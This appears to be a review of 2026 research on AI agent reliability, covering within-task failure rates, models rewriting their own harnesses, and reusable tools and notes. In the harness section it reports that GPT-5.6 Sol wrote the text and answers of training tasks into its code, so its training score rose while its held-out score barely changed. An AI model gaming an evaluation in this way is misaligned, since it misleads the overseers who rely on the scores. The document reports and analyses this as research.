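A curve of success rate against task length can suggest that the risk of failure falls as an agent works, even when the risk is constant within each task. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The overall success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard rate would give 34% on two-hour tasks and 12% on four-hour tasks, but the mixture gives 45% and 36%, because the agent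 fails nearly all of the hard tasks at these lengths and still completes most of the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Data that mix different agents can mislead even when researchers watch every step. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 episodes of a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Agents took the small reward at the first step in about 6% of episodes and at some point in about 17%, so the pooled hazard rate fell from about 6% to an average of well under 1% per step. The episodes combine eight models, all small or fairly old, with personas that included children who craved marshmallows. GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B had a spike of early failures, while Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3-235B were more reliable.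 The episodes that continue past the first step come disproportionately from the patient agents, so the pooled rate would fall even if no agent became more patient.

### Running the same task twice

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 is compatible with any value of k from 0.6 upwards within individual tasks. The curve therefore can't show whether the hazard rate within a task is falling, constant or rising. The same holds for METR's type of curve unless it is steep. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard rate but differed in difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, which anyone looking only at the curve would take for a strongly falling hazard rate.

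Repeated runs of the same tasks show how much the tasks differ in difficulty for the agent, which the single-run curve does not. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of a certain length. If all the tasks are equally hard for it, each run is like a coin toss, and it succeeds on both of two runs 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, it succeeds on both runs 50% of the time.

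The step from there to hazard rates takes a comparison between lengths. To succeed twice on a one-hour task, an agent has to get through two hours of risk. If the hazard rate is constant, that is exactly as hard as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. The double-success rate on one-hour tasks should then equal the ordinary success rate on two-hour tasks. If the risk rises during a task, the second hour is more dangerous than the first, so the two-hour task is harder than two one-hour runs and the double-success rate comes out higher. If the risk falls, it comes out lower. In Zhao's model, the double-success rate at length t equals the single-success rate at length

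2^(1/k) × t.

For one curve Zhao uses as an illustration, the double-success rate at the 50% horizon is 33% when k is 0.8, 36% when k is 1 and 43% when k is 2.

Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. They share 155 tasks. In the older release, GPT-5's double-success rate at a given task length matched its single-success rate on tasks only about 20% longer. If the hazard rate were constant, those tasks would have been twice as long. The table gives the number of leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) whose entire 95% interval indicated a rising hazard rate.

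| Runs or tasks included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | Not possible | 0 of 6 |

These intervals are evidence against an average hazard rate that stays level or falls throughout the task, but they don't show that the rate rises at every point. In the analyses that Zhao counts as formal evidence, no model had an interval wholly on the side of a falling hazard rate, though this doesn't rule out a decline.

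Pairs from different batches are a useful check because runs launched together may share a cause of failure, such as a server fault. Those runs would then succeed or fail together too often, making the hazard rate seem to rise. All five leading models in the older release pass this check. For two of them, o3 and GPT-5, the ordinary curve was already steep enough to suggest the same thing.

The newer release is harder to interpret. METR timed people on some tasks and estimated how long they would take on others. Most of the leading models show a rising hazard rate when Zhao combines the two kinds of task, but none does when either kind is analysed alone. Smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, which may explain part of the difference. The rise may also result from combining two kinds of task that differ in some way, or from errors in the human times. Zhao names both of these explanations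 but couldn't identify either as the cause.

All of this depends on assumptions that METR's data can't verify. Repeated runs of a task must be independent, except that the analysis comparing batches allows runs within a batch to be linked. The spread of difficulty must be the same for long tasks as for short ones. METR must not have rerun tasks in a way that depends on how hard they were at different lengths, and the type of curve METR uses must describe the success rates correctly. Zhao also made many comparisons without adjusting for their number. The work is a single-author preprint from November 2026. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, and reports personally checking the proofs and results.

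Even if the result holds, a rising hazard rate could mean two things. The agent may become more likely to fail as it works, as it would if earlier errors caused later ones. This reading assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If it isn't, the result may only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a person needs, for instance because long tasks require ideas that short ones never do. Context and accumulated errors would be the likelier limits in the first case, and raw capability in the second. METR's data fit both readings, and telling them apart would require running the same task at several lengths. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) therefore recommends treating a falling success curve as evidence about how agents will perform in use, but not about why they fail.

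## Which models can usefully rewrite their own harness?

An agent that rewrites its own harness has to work out why its runs fail, which a success rate alone doesn't show. In recent experiments, most models could repair faults that ended a run, such as an output too long for the context window. They differed more on faults with less obvious causes, and one model made its harness considerably worse. How capable the model needs to be also depends on how much of the diagnosis and testing the surrounding loop does.

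### The editing loop

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) follows the usual cycle of running tasks, grouping failures, patching the harness and testing the patch, but one frozen model both solves the tasks and writes the patches. The evaluation system groups failures by what the test rejected and what the agent did to cause it. For instance, two runs may both fail because a file is missing, but they need different edits if one agent never wrote the file and the other deleted it.

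The model then receives these groups and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. One edit for the open model MiniMax M2.5 made the harness interrupt the model after 50 tool messages with an instruction to stop repeating itself, choose the smallest remaining step and run one test.

The loop tests each edit on two sets of tasks. The model has seen failures from one set but never sees records from the other. The loop keeps an edit only if the number of passes rises on at least one set and falls on neither.

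The idea of a self-rewriting program is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) was a theoretical program that would change its own code once it had proved that the change was beneficial. Later systems test their changes instead of proving them beneficial. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), applied recursive self-improvement to code generation. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own source code. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the versions it produces in an archive and picks one at each step as the parent of the next. It favours versions with high scores but does not always pick the current best, so the search can return to an older version if the newest one stops leading to improvements.

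### Four models edit the harness they run on

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) gave the models much less help. Four frozen models each started from the same 49-line harness, which contained a short system prompt, a tool for running commands and the basic agent loop. The harness didn't limit output length or how long commands could run, and it had no compaction.

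In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 60 new tasks. It then received the complete records of those runs, with no summary or grouping of the failures, and could edit any part of its harness. It also ran on this harness while editing, so a bad edit could make the next round of editing harder. The agent could add up to 500 lines in the first round and 100 in the last, and it left notes for later rounds. A new version had to run without crashing, but the loop did not check whether it scored better than the old one.

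The tasks came from five benchmarks:

- Terminal-Bench 2.1, long engineering jobs on a command line,
- GAIA2, requests in simulated phone apps where new messages arrive over time,
- OfficeQA Pro, calculations from old US Treasury documents,
- τ³-Bench banking, conversations with a simulated bank customer,
- SWE-Bench Pro, faults in large software projects.

Xu scored the final harnesses on held-out tasks, which came from the same benchmarks but which the agents never attempted while editing. In an earlier trial run, training scores alone would have overstated the improvement. After ten rounds of editing on GAIA2 alone, with only 12 runs to read in each, GPT-5.6 Sol had written the text and answers of training tasks into its code. Its score rose from 32% to 55% on the training tasks but only from 44% to 47% on the held-out ones.

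The table gives average scores on the held-out tasks. The last column gives each model's score in a harness built by engineers, which was Claude Code for the GLM models and OpenAI's Codex for the GPT models.

| Model | Starting harness | After five rounds | Change (95% interval) | Engineers' harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75 | 59.01 | +5.26 (1.4 to 9.1) | 58.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.69 | 60.64 | +4.95 (1.5 to 8.6) | 59.56 |
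| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18 | 55.12 | +1.93 (−2.0 to 6.0) | 54.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47 | 37.24 | −9.23 (−13.8 to −4.8) | 54.77 |

GLM-5.3's and Sol's harnesses did about as well as the engineers'. GLM-5.3-Flash's gain is small enough to be chance, but Luna's loss is too large to be. Sol's figure is the average of three separate attempts, all within a point of each other. Xu ran the other models once each.

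All four models added output truncation and compaction in the first round, and command time limits by the second. After five rounds, none of their held-out runs exceeded the model's input limit.

This repair made a large difference on BrowseComp-Plus, one of five other benchmarks Xu used to test Sol's harness. There, the agent answers research questions from about 100,000 web pages stored as files. A broad search can print tens of millions of characters, while Sol accepts at most 258,400 tokens at a time. The starting harness put the whole output into the history, so the next request failed and the run ended on 65 of 100 questions. With truncation, Sol saw only part of the output, narrowed its searches and answered 57 of those 65 correctly. Its overall score rose from 34 to 90, close to the 93 it reached with Codex.

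Sol's average over the five new benchmarks rose by 12.47 points, but BrowseComp-Plus alone accounts for 11.2 of them. The average gain on the other four was 1.58 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Sol's harness therefore helped a lot on BrowseComp-Plus, where the starting harness kept crashing, and made little difference elsewhere. It did no visible harm on kinds of task that Sol had never seen while editing.

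### How GPT-5.6 Luna made its harness worse

Luna fixed the overflow too, but its version of compaction could delete everything except the system prompt and the task description. An agent that lost something it needed had to look for it again, which made its runs longer.

Luna attributed the longer runs in the records to the agent repeating useless attempts. Over the next three rounds, it cut the amount of history that survived compaction from 480,000 characters to 48,000, which made the original problem worse.

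The damage was greatest in tasks where the agent deals with a user. The user's requests reach the model as tool results, so compaction could delete them like any other old output. In 89 of 100 held-out runs on GAIA2, the agent received the user's request and then deleted it. It would go on inspecting the simulated apps with no record of its task. Across the five benchmarks, the share of runs that reached the time limit rose from 6% to 31%.

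The agent lost its goal because the harness removed it from the context, but the underlying mistake was Luna's explanation of the longer runs. The records showed the request arriving and then disappearing, which was evidence for the right explanation.

Luna scored 8.3 points higher with Codex than with the starting harness, so its trouble was not an inability to use a good harness. It also improved its own harness in some easier conditions. In trial runs that used only Terminal-Bench tasks and a higher reasoning setting, its held-out score rose from 52% to 62% with three different batch sizes, though a single round of editing on 120 runs added only one point. Xu suggests the full experiment is harder because the model must read records from five kinds of work and foresee how an edit for one will affect the others.

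In the first of its three attempts, Sol made the same kind of mistake as Luna, with less damage. Its compaction deleted old messages, including bank customers' requests. Compaction occurred in 11 of the held-out banking runs, and only one of those succeeded. In the other two attempts, Sol kept every message and shortened only the long tool outputs. Whether a model chooses a dangerous form of compaction therefore seems to be partly luck. Luna made only one attempt, so we can't tell how often it would choose that form or keep making it worse.

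Sol also broke its harness in a later stage, when Xu continued the editing for two rounds on a new benchmark mixed with some old tasks. The instructions for a messaging tool said that sending a message ended the agent's turn, so Sol added a rule that ended the whole task once the agent sent a message. Some GAIA2 tasks require more work after a message. Sol had solved 8 of 20 held-out tasks of this type before the change and solved none afterwards. None of the old tasks in that round were of this type, so the records didn't show the problem.

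### Was context or capability the limit?

Xu's results support two explanations of what limited these agents. One is context, because the starting harness handled it badly and fixing that brought most of the gain. The other is model capability, because the models had the same faulty harness and records, but only some made the right repairs.

To see where the gains came from, Xu sorted failed runs into errors, timeouts and wrong answers. Errors are runs that ended abnormally, for example because a request was too long for the model, while wrong answers are runs that finished normally with a bad result. Xu then paired old-harness and new-harness runs of the same task and attributed each difference in score to how the worse run ended. The table shows the results in percentage points.

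| Model and tasks | Errors | Timeouts | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, five new benchmarks | +12.02 | −0.13 | +0.57 | +12.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, original benchmarks | +2.51 | +2.52 | −0.07 | +4.95 |
| GLM-5.3, original benchmarks | +0.77 | +1.20 | +3.29 | +5.26 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, original benchmarks | +1.31 | +2.78 | −2.15 | +1.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original benchmarks | +0.63 | −5.66 | −4.20 | −9.23 |

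The case for context is strongest on the new benchmarks. Nearly all of Sol's gain there came from preventing errors, and nearly all of those errors were requests over the input limit. On the original benchmarks, only half of the gain came from preventing errors, and the other half came from preventing timeouts, which can be unrelated to context. In one run with the starting harness, GLM-5.3-Flash ran a command to start a mail service and waited more than twelve minutes for it to return, until the task's time ran out. With its evolved harness, the command was cut off after 238 seconds, and the model started the service in the background and passed.

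Capability explains more of the differences between models. All four fixed the overflow, so that repair can't explain why two gained about five points and one lost nine. Luna's score with Codex shows that a better harness was possible for it, and it had the evidence to avoid its worst mistake. Luna lacked the ability to diagnose failures by tracing them to their causes in the records.

How well a model solves tasks in general does not predict very well how usefully it can rewrite its own harness. Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash scored almost the same in the engineers' harnesses, 54.8 and 54.3, but their results after editing their own harnesses were nearly 18 points apart. GLM-5.3-Flash also did well when the fault was obvious. In the later stage, nearly all of its first tasks with images or video timed out because its harness had no way to show it an image. It added a viewing tool in the next round.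 Over the two rounds, its held-out score on such tasks rose by 17 points, compared with 10 for Sol.

GLM-5.3 is a partial exception to the idea that editing mainly prevents crashes, because more than half of its gain came from runs that had previously finished with wrong answers. Xu takes this as evidence that a better harness can improve how well a model solves problems. But some of these wrong answers may have been harness faults. The starting harness ended a task whenever the model replied without calling a tool, even if the model had not yet saved its answer or sent it to the user. Such a run would count as a wrong answer even if the model had solved the problem. GLM-5.3 added a check that returned these replies to the model and prompted it to confirm that it had delivered the result.

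Sol also added an independent review, in which the harness clears the conversation and has the model check its work with only the task and the files in view. Sol had written in its notes that a second look in the same conversation tends to repeat the reasoning of the first. On one question about US Treasury data, Sol first calculated 42,587 million euros with both harnesses. In the review, it searched the documents again, found that a later issue had revised the figures, and corrected the answer to 44,174 million. Overall, though, Sol had no net reduction in wrong answers. Xu did not test the mechanisms separately, so it is unclear whether the review rarely changed the result or other edits cancelled its benefit.

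### Does it matter which model writes the edits?

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found surprisingly little evidence that better models write better edits, which we would expect if diagnosis is the limit. Xu's design uses the same model to write the edits and solve the tasks, but this study separated the two roles and tested seven models as editors for the same three solvers.

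On each of three benchmarks, the best and worst editors differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. The ranking also changed between benchmarks. Edits by Qwen3-235B produced the largest average gain on SWE-bench Verified (8.2 points) but the smallest on a test of tool use (0.6 points). The smallest model in the study, Qwen3.5-9B, was the best editor on SkillsBench, which covers procedures in many fields. Its edits raised scores by 3.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.6's raised them by 2.3.

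In one example, an agent writing a data query left out a filter for events that marked the end of a job. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill, a set of instructions that the agent can load when it needs them. Both skills contained the same steps, and the agent solved the task with either one.

The editors in this study had an easier job than Xu's models. They could change skills and, on one benchmark, prompts and memories, but not the code that runs the loop. A poor skill may waste the agent's time, but it can't delete a user's request from the history. The choice of solvers also limited how much the editors' results could differ. Two of the three solvers, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained less than three points on SWE-bench Verified from the best of the three editors tested with every solver. Good and bad editors will look much alike when even good edits add so little.

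The gain depended more on which model used the edits than on which model wrote them. The table shows each solver's starting score and its gain with the best of those three editors, in percentage points. The last column shows how often the solver followed the skills it loaded on SkillsBench, as judged by another language model.

| Solver | SWE-bench, start | SWE-bench, gain | SkillsBench, start | SkillsBench, gain | Followed the skill |
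|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 15.1 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 2.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 | 25.6 | 5.8 | 76% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that models of middling ability benefit most. On SWE-bench Verified, the weakest model gained little despite having the most room to improve. One reason may be that it often failed to load the instructions. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, while Opus did so in 96%. Qwen3-32B's adherence score also fell during a run, from 0.52 just after loading a skill to 0.13 at the end, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80. This looks like goal loss in which an agent ignores an instruction that is still in its context.

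They attribute the strongest models' small gains to a ceiling, since these models already solve most of the tasks. That is plausible for SWE-bench Verified but not for SkillsBench, where Opus failed three-quarters of the tasks at the start and still gained only 5.8 points. The pattern there is also less regular, with Qwen3-32B gaining as much as Opus and Qwen3-235B gaining the least. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that extra harness structure mainly helps weaker models on short problems and stronger models on complex ones.

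The editing models differed much more when they could rewrite harness code. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models improve a harness for the same solver, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, over up to 20 rounds. The solver's held-out score started at 29.7. GPT-5.6 Sol's edits raised it by 16.6 points and Claude Opus 4.8's by 16.1, but Gemma-4-31B's raised it by only 6.2. With a set of harnesses that engineers had built for the different kinds of task, the solver scored 17.8 points above its starting score.

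Even the weakest editor helped, but the best helped more than twice as much. In the middle of the ranking, a model's size did not reliably predict how much it helped. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code.

Most of the improvement came from adding missing tools. The initial harness could run commands and submit an answer but had no dedicated web search tools. Sol added these and a cleaner that removed clutter from web pages, and the solver's score on search tasks rose from 11.7 to 44.5. Search tasks accounted for about 13 of the 16.6 points Sol gained. On office work, which needs more specialised procedures, the best editor raised the score by 3.3 points and two lowered it slightly.

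The gap between editors may be somewhat exaggerated. Huang and colleagues ran each editor once, and they chose tasks where changing the harness affected the results. They identified these tasks using harnesses written by four models, three of which (Sol, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2) then took the top three places. The selection may have favoured tasks that suit the kind of harness these models write.

In one test of self-improvement, GLM-5.2 edited its own harness and raised its overall score from 38.0 to 48.4 and its score on general agent tasks from 73.4 to 80.3. When Qwen3.7-Max edited the harness for GLM-5.2 instead, the overall score rose to 42.7, but the score on general agent tasks fell to 46.9. This shows that an edit can badly damage one kind of work while the average improves, but one comparison can't show that models are the best editors of their own harnesses.

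Even the best editor, Sol, was weak at diagnosis. Huang and colleagues report that it tended to react to overall scores instead of working out from the logs what had caused the failures. When different kinds of task needed different treatment, it added separate rules for each kind rather than looking for a mechanism that would work for all. Its harness also still lacked compaction, so the history kept growing.

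### Making diagnosis easier

A weaker model may edit its harness successfully if the loop groups failures by cause, limits which parts the model can change, and tests every edit. The Self-Harness experiments used such a loop with three models, and all three improved on all three benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed, across all tasks, before and after the edits.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
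|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had by far the lowest starting scores and gained the most points on two of the three benchmarks. In one early run, it wrote the required program, failed several times to edit it, deleted it and stopped. The model later added a simple fix to its own harness, an instruction to create the file at once whenever an error reported it missing. In a run with the new harness, the model rebuilt the program, corrected it and left the file in place.

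The test scores somewhat overstate the gains. Zhang and colleagues call the second set of tasks "held-out" because the model never sees its records, but results on that set help decide which edits are kept. An edit with no real effect would still be kept about 30% of the time by chance, assuming the two sets vary independently and 10% to 50% of comparisons on each end in a tie. A lucky result can therefore both cause an edit to be kept and inflate the final score. Luck could explain some of the smaller gains, such as GLM-5's 3.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, but hardly its 40.6 points on AppWorld.

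A test of this kind would probably have rejected at least some of Luna's cuts to its history, because they made many runs time out. But testing every proposed edit would multiply the cost of running the tasks, which already made up more than 90% of the cost of evolution in Xu's experiment. The total ranged from $23 for GLM-5.3-Flash to $650 for Sol's first attempt. A test also detects only the kinds of damage that its tasks cover, so it would have missed Sol's faulty rule if none of its tasks continued after a message.

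Better evidence can also help the model that edits the harness. Earlier archive-based systems showed it one failed run at a time, which makes it hard to tell a fault in the harness from an accident. The Mendel Gödel Machine adds two kinds of comparison. In one, the model is shown two runs by the same agent on different tasks, so that it can look for a recurring fault. In the other, it gets runs by two different agents on the same task, ideally one that failed and one that succeeded, so that it can adapt the successful agent's approach for use in its own code.

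Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why comparisons should help:

chance that an edit fixes a fault = s × (share of suspected parts that are really faulty),

where s is the chance of a successful repair once the editor has picked a faulty part. Suppose that a failed task depends on ten parts of the harness and one is broken. An editor that picks a suspect at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If a second failed task has the same cause and shares only two of those parts, the chance rises to 50%. With s at 80%, the chance of a fix goes from 8% to 40%. The benefit depends on the two failures having the same cause, and an editor that wrongly assumes they do could rule out the part that is really broken.

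In a test with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 60 programming tasks from the Polyglot benchmark, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%. HGM, an archive-based system that uses single failures, raised it to 77.9% with the same budget of 200 task runs and 24 edits.

Results on other benchmarks are better evidence that the harness itself improved. When Liu and colleagues moved the Polyglot harnesses to SWE-bench Pro without further editing, the score rose from 16.7% to 26.7% with the Mendel Gödel Machine's version and fell to 13.3% with HGM's. On software faults in several programming languages, the score rose from 41.7% to 55.0% with the Mendel Gödel Machine's version and to 43.3% with HGM's.

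It is less clear how much each kind of comparison contributes. The version without comparisons between agents scored 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below HGM, even though it still had a kind of comparison that HGM lacks. The difference is about two tasks, and Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeated runs, so it may be due to chance.

Comparisons also can't fully replace diagnosis. Liu and colleagues note that the underlying model must still be able to tell from the records what went wrong, and that a model specialised in coding may improve itself less than a weaker coder with better general reasoning. Luna's misreading of its longer runs fits this concern.

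## What happens as an agent's own tools and notes pile up?

Besides rewriting its harness, an agent can save tools and notes for later tasks. Each one may make later work easier, but a mistake in an early tool or note can spread to everything that relies on it. In experiments, some strong models improved a great deal this way. Weaker models sometimes did worse than with no tools or notes, and improvements often didn't carry over to other kinds of work.

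### How a faulty tool spreads

Stored skill libraries go back to Voyager (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft. When Voyager writes a program that works, it saves the program with a description. In later tasks, it searches the library by description and can build new programs from old ones.

Suppose an agent orders stock for a chain of shops. It has to read the shops' sales files every week, so it writes a loader that turns them into a table. Later it writes a second tool that uses the loader to add up monthly sales, and a third that uses those totals to decide how much to order. One shop writes large quantities with a comma, as in "1,200". The loader can't read these as numbers and skips them without a warning. The agent tested the loader on a file with no quantity above 999, so the test passed.

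In one month, the shops sell 10,000 units, including two sales of 1,200 units each. The loader drops those two sales, so the second tool reports 7,600 units and the third orders 24% too little stock, although both work correctly on the numbers they receive. When the shops run out, the agent saves a note to raise every order by 32%, which hides the fault. Months later, the agent repairs the loader and the totals are right, but the note still applies, so it orders 13,200 units for sales of 10,000.

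The table lists one way the agent could have failed at each step in building and reusing these tools, and the limit each failure suggests.

| Step | Possible failure | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a need | The agent keeps reading every file by hand | Context, if compaction removed the earlier repetitions; otherwise capability |
| Specify the tool | It doesn't mention commas | Context, if it had never seen such a file or overlooked it |
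| Write the code | The code doesn't do what the specification requires | Capability |
| Test it | Every quantity in the test is small | Capability, or goal focus if the agent only pursues a passing test |
| Store it | The description omits the untested cases | Context, because later sessions lack this information |
| Find it again | The agent overlooks the loader and writes another | Context |
| Build on it | The agent trusts totals that contradict the sales files | Context, if it sees only the totals; capability, if it sees both |

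The usual test for raw capability can show why the model failed in some of these cases. If the model spots the fault when given only the loader and a file with a comma, it missed it earlier because of context or focus.

### Writing tools in the middle of a task

*LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the early steps, from noticing the need for a tool to using it. The agent starts with a harness of about 100 lines that can only run shell commands. The opening prompt explains how to write tools as scripts and adds that they need not be general. After every command, the harness adds a short reminder to the output, telling the agent to review its steps and decide whether a new tool would help.

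Some of the resulting tools save context, such as a search tool that skips irrelevant folders and prints only the first 20 matches. Others make errors visible. The standard editing command sed reports success even when the text it should replace isn't in the file. The agent's own editing tool prints a warning when this happens.

The table shows the percentage of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that each model solved with the basic harness and with tool-writing added.

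| Model | Basic harness | With tool-writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 |

The reminder after each command seems to matter. On a random sample of 50 of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% with the basic harness, 64% with the opening instructions added and 76% with both the instructions and the reminder. It wrote almost as many tools without the reminder (2.9 per task, compared with 3.3), so the reminder may have led to better-chosen tools rather than just more of them. But the 12-point gain from the reminder amounts to only six tasks, and the sample probably exaggerates it, because writing tools raised the model's score by 14 points on these 50 tasks but by less than five on all 500.

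A much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, fell from 44% to 14% on the 50 tasks. It often failed to identify what the tools were for and got stuck in loops. A loss of 15 tasks is too large to be chance, so a model seems to need some minimum ability to benefit from the tools. Xia, Wang and colleagues also argue that stronger models gain more, but the evidence for this is weaker, because GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Pro each gained 3.2 points on the full 500 tasks.

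Live-SWE-agent throws its tools away after each task, so a faulty tool can't harm the next task. This also means it adapts rather than improves itself, by the definition used here.

### Which flaws survive repair

A tool an agent will reuse has to be more reliable than one it writes for a single task. *Tool-Genesis*, a benchmark by Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), gives a model a description of what users need but no specification. The model has to write the interface for a set of tools (their names, purposes and inputs) and then the code. The benchmark has 86 of these sets, containing 508 tools.

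Xia, Hu and colleagues separately score whether the tools start, how closely their interface matches a reference version, and whether they give the right output in hidden tests, which include invalid inputs and boundary cases. They then measure the tools' usefulness by having a fixed agent based on Qwen3-14B carry out tasks with them. Each model writing the tools gets either a single attempt or up to ten steps in which it can run and repair its code.

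| Model and method | Tools start | Interface | Strict tests | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, single attempt | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.1, with repairs | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, single attempt | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with repairs | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B, single attempt | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B, with repairs | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

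A tool that doesn't start can't pass tests or help anyone, so an early flaw can ruin every later score. Gemini's single attempts failed mostly because the tools didn't start. Once Gemini could run its code, nearly all its tools started, and their usefulness rose almost sixfold.

Flaws that crash a tool are comparatively easy to repair because the crash produces an error message. The remaining flaws are more like the one in the sales loader, where the tool starts and accepts the right inputs but gives wrong answers in some cases. With repairs, the share of Qwen3-14B's work that passed the first stage rose from 18% to 84%, but the share that passed all four stages rose only from 4% to 8%. For the much larger Qwen3-235B, the share that passed all four rose from 9% to 30%. Capability is the most likely reason for the difference, since the prompts are short and the model starts without a history.

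The low test scores may still make the tools look worse than they are. The tests compare a tool's output with a reference output, partly by data field names, so a working tool that labels its results differently loses points. The published formula for the usefulness score also gives a task zero whenever the reference tools handle it perfectly, however good the new tools are. The scores above come from the paper's main table, but several figures in its text contradict that table. For example, Gemini's strict test score after repairs is 0.726 in the text and 0.255 in the table.

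### Notes carried from task to task

A note is harder to check than a tool because an agent can't run it and look for an error. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two note-keeping methods on web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory records the steps of successful runs and puts every record in later prompts. ReasoningBank draws more general lessons from successes and failures and retrieves only those that seem relevant. The agents worked through a long series of tasks, and the harness reported after each one whether they had succeeded.

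Earlier experiments had usually presented the tasks in numerical order, which Ye and colleagues found runs roughly from easy to hard on most of the benchmarks. On parts of WebArena, a set of 812 tasks, an agent without notes succeeds about 75% of the time at first but less than 40% later on. They therefore repeated the experiments with the tasks shuffled. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with ReasoningBank, averaged over three runs.

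| Model and benchmark | No notes | Notes, usual order | Notes, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, WebArena | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 and 50.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, VisualWebArena | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 and 56.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, WebArena | 40.6 | 40.5 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, WebArena | 49.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |

In the usual order, notes raised GPT-5-mini's WebArena score by 1.5 points, a gain that could still be chance after three more runs. In the two shuffled orders, they lowered it by an average of about 4.5 points. The other two models also did better with the usual order than with a shuffled one. But shuffling didn't hurt ReasoningBank on VisualWebArena, where tasks involve images.

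Notes also tended to make results less predictable. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, GPT-5-mini's best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without notes and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across both methods and three benchmarks, the spread between runs increased in 17 of 24 comparisons. An early success or failure changes the notes, which then affect later tasks, so small differences can grow. But the evidence for a general effect is modest, because three runs give a poor estimate of spread, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro the spread increased in only 5 of 12 comparisons.

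Ye and colleagues found one note that had spread much like the faulty loader. In one task, the agent had to determine whether a person could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to a university within an hour. The map website did not show a route, so the agent took the coordinates from the page's URL, calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, and multiplied it by 1.3 to allow for roads. It correctly answered yes and saved the method as a reliable fallback. In other runs too, the earlier a note about this formula entered the collection, the more often the agent retrieved it for later map tasks, including some that needed the website's own routes.

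Other notes recommended using programming interfaces, although the agent could only use a browser. Some included instructions to ask the user for confirmation when there was no user to reply, which could leave the agent waiting until time ran out. The model that wrote the notes had no description of these restrictions, so missing information was at least part of the problem.

Unclear tasks also led the agent to save bad lessons. One request mentioned jaw-grinding and asked for "something that could alleviate the problem." The intended answer was a mouth guard from the shopping site, but the agent gave medical advice. When it was told that it had failed, it saved a note to collect more details from a patient before giving such advice. In another task, the agent correctly reported spending of $0.00, but the scoring program accepted only "0", so the agent made a note to check for purchases under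 other accounts.

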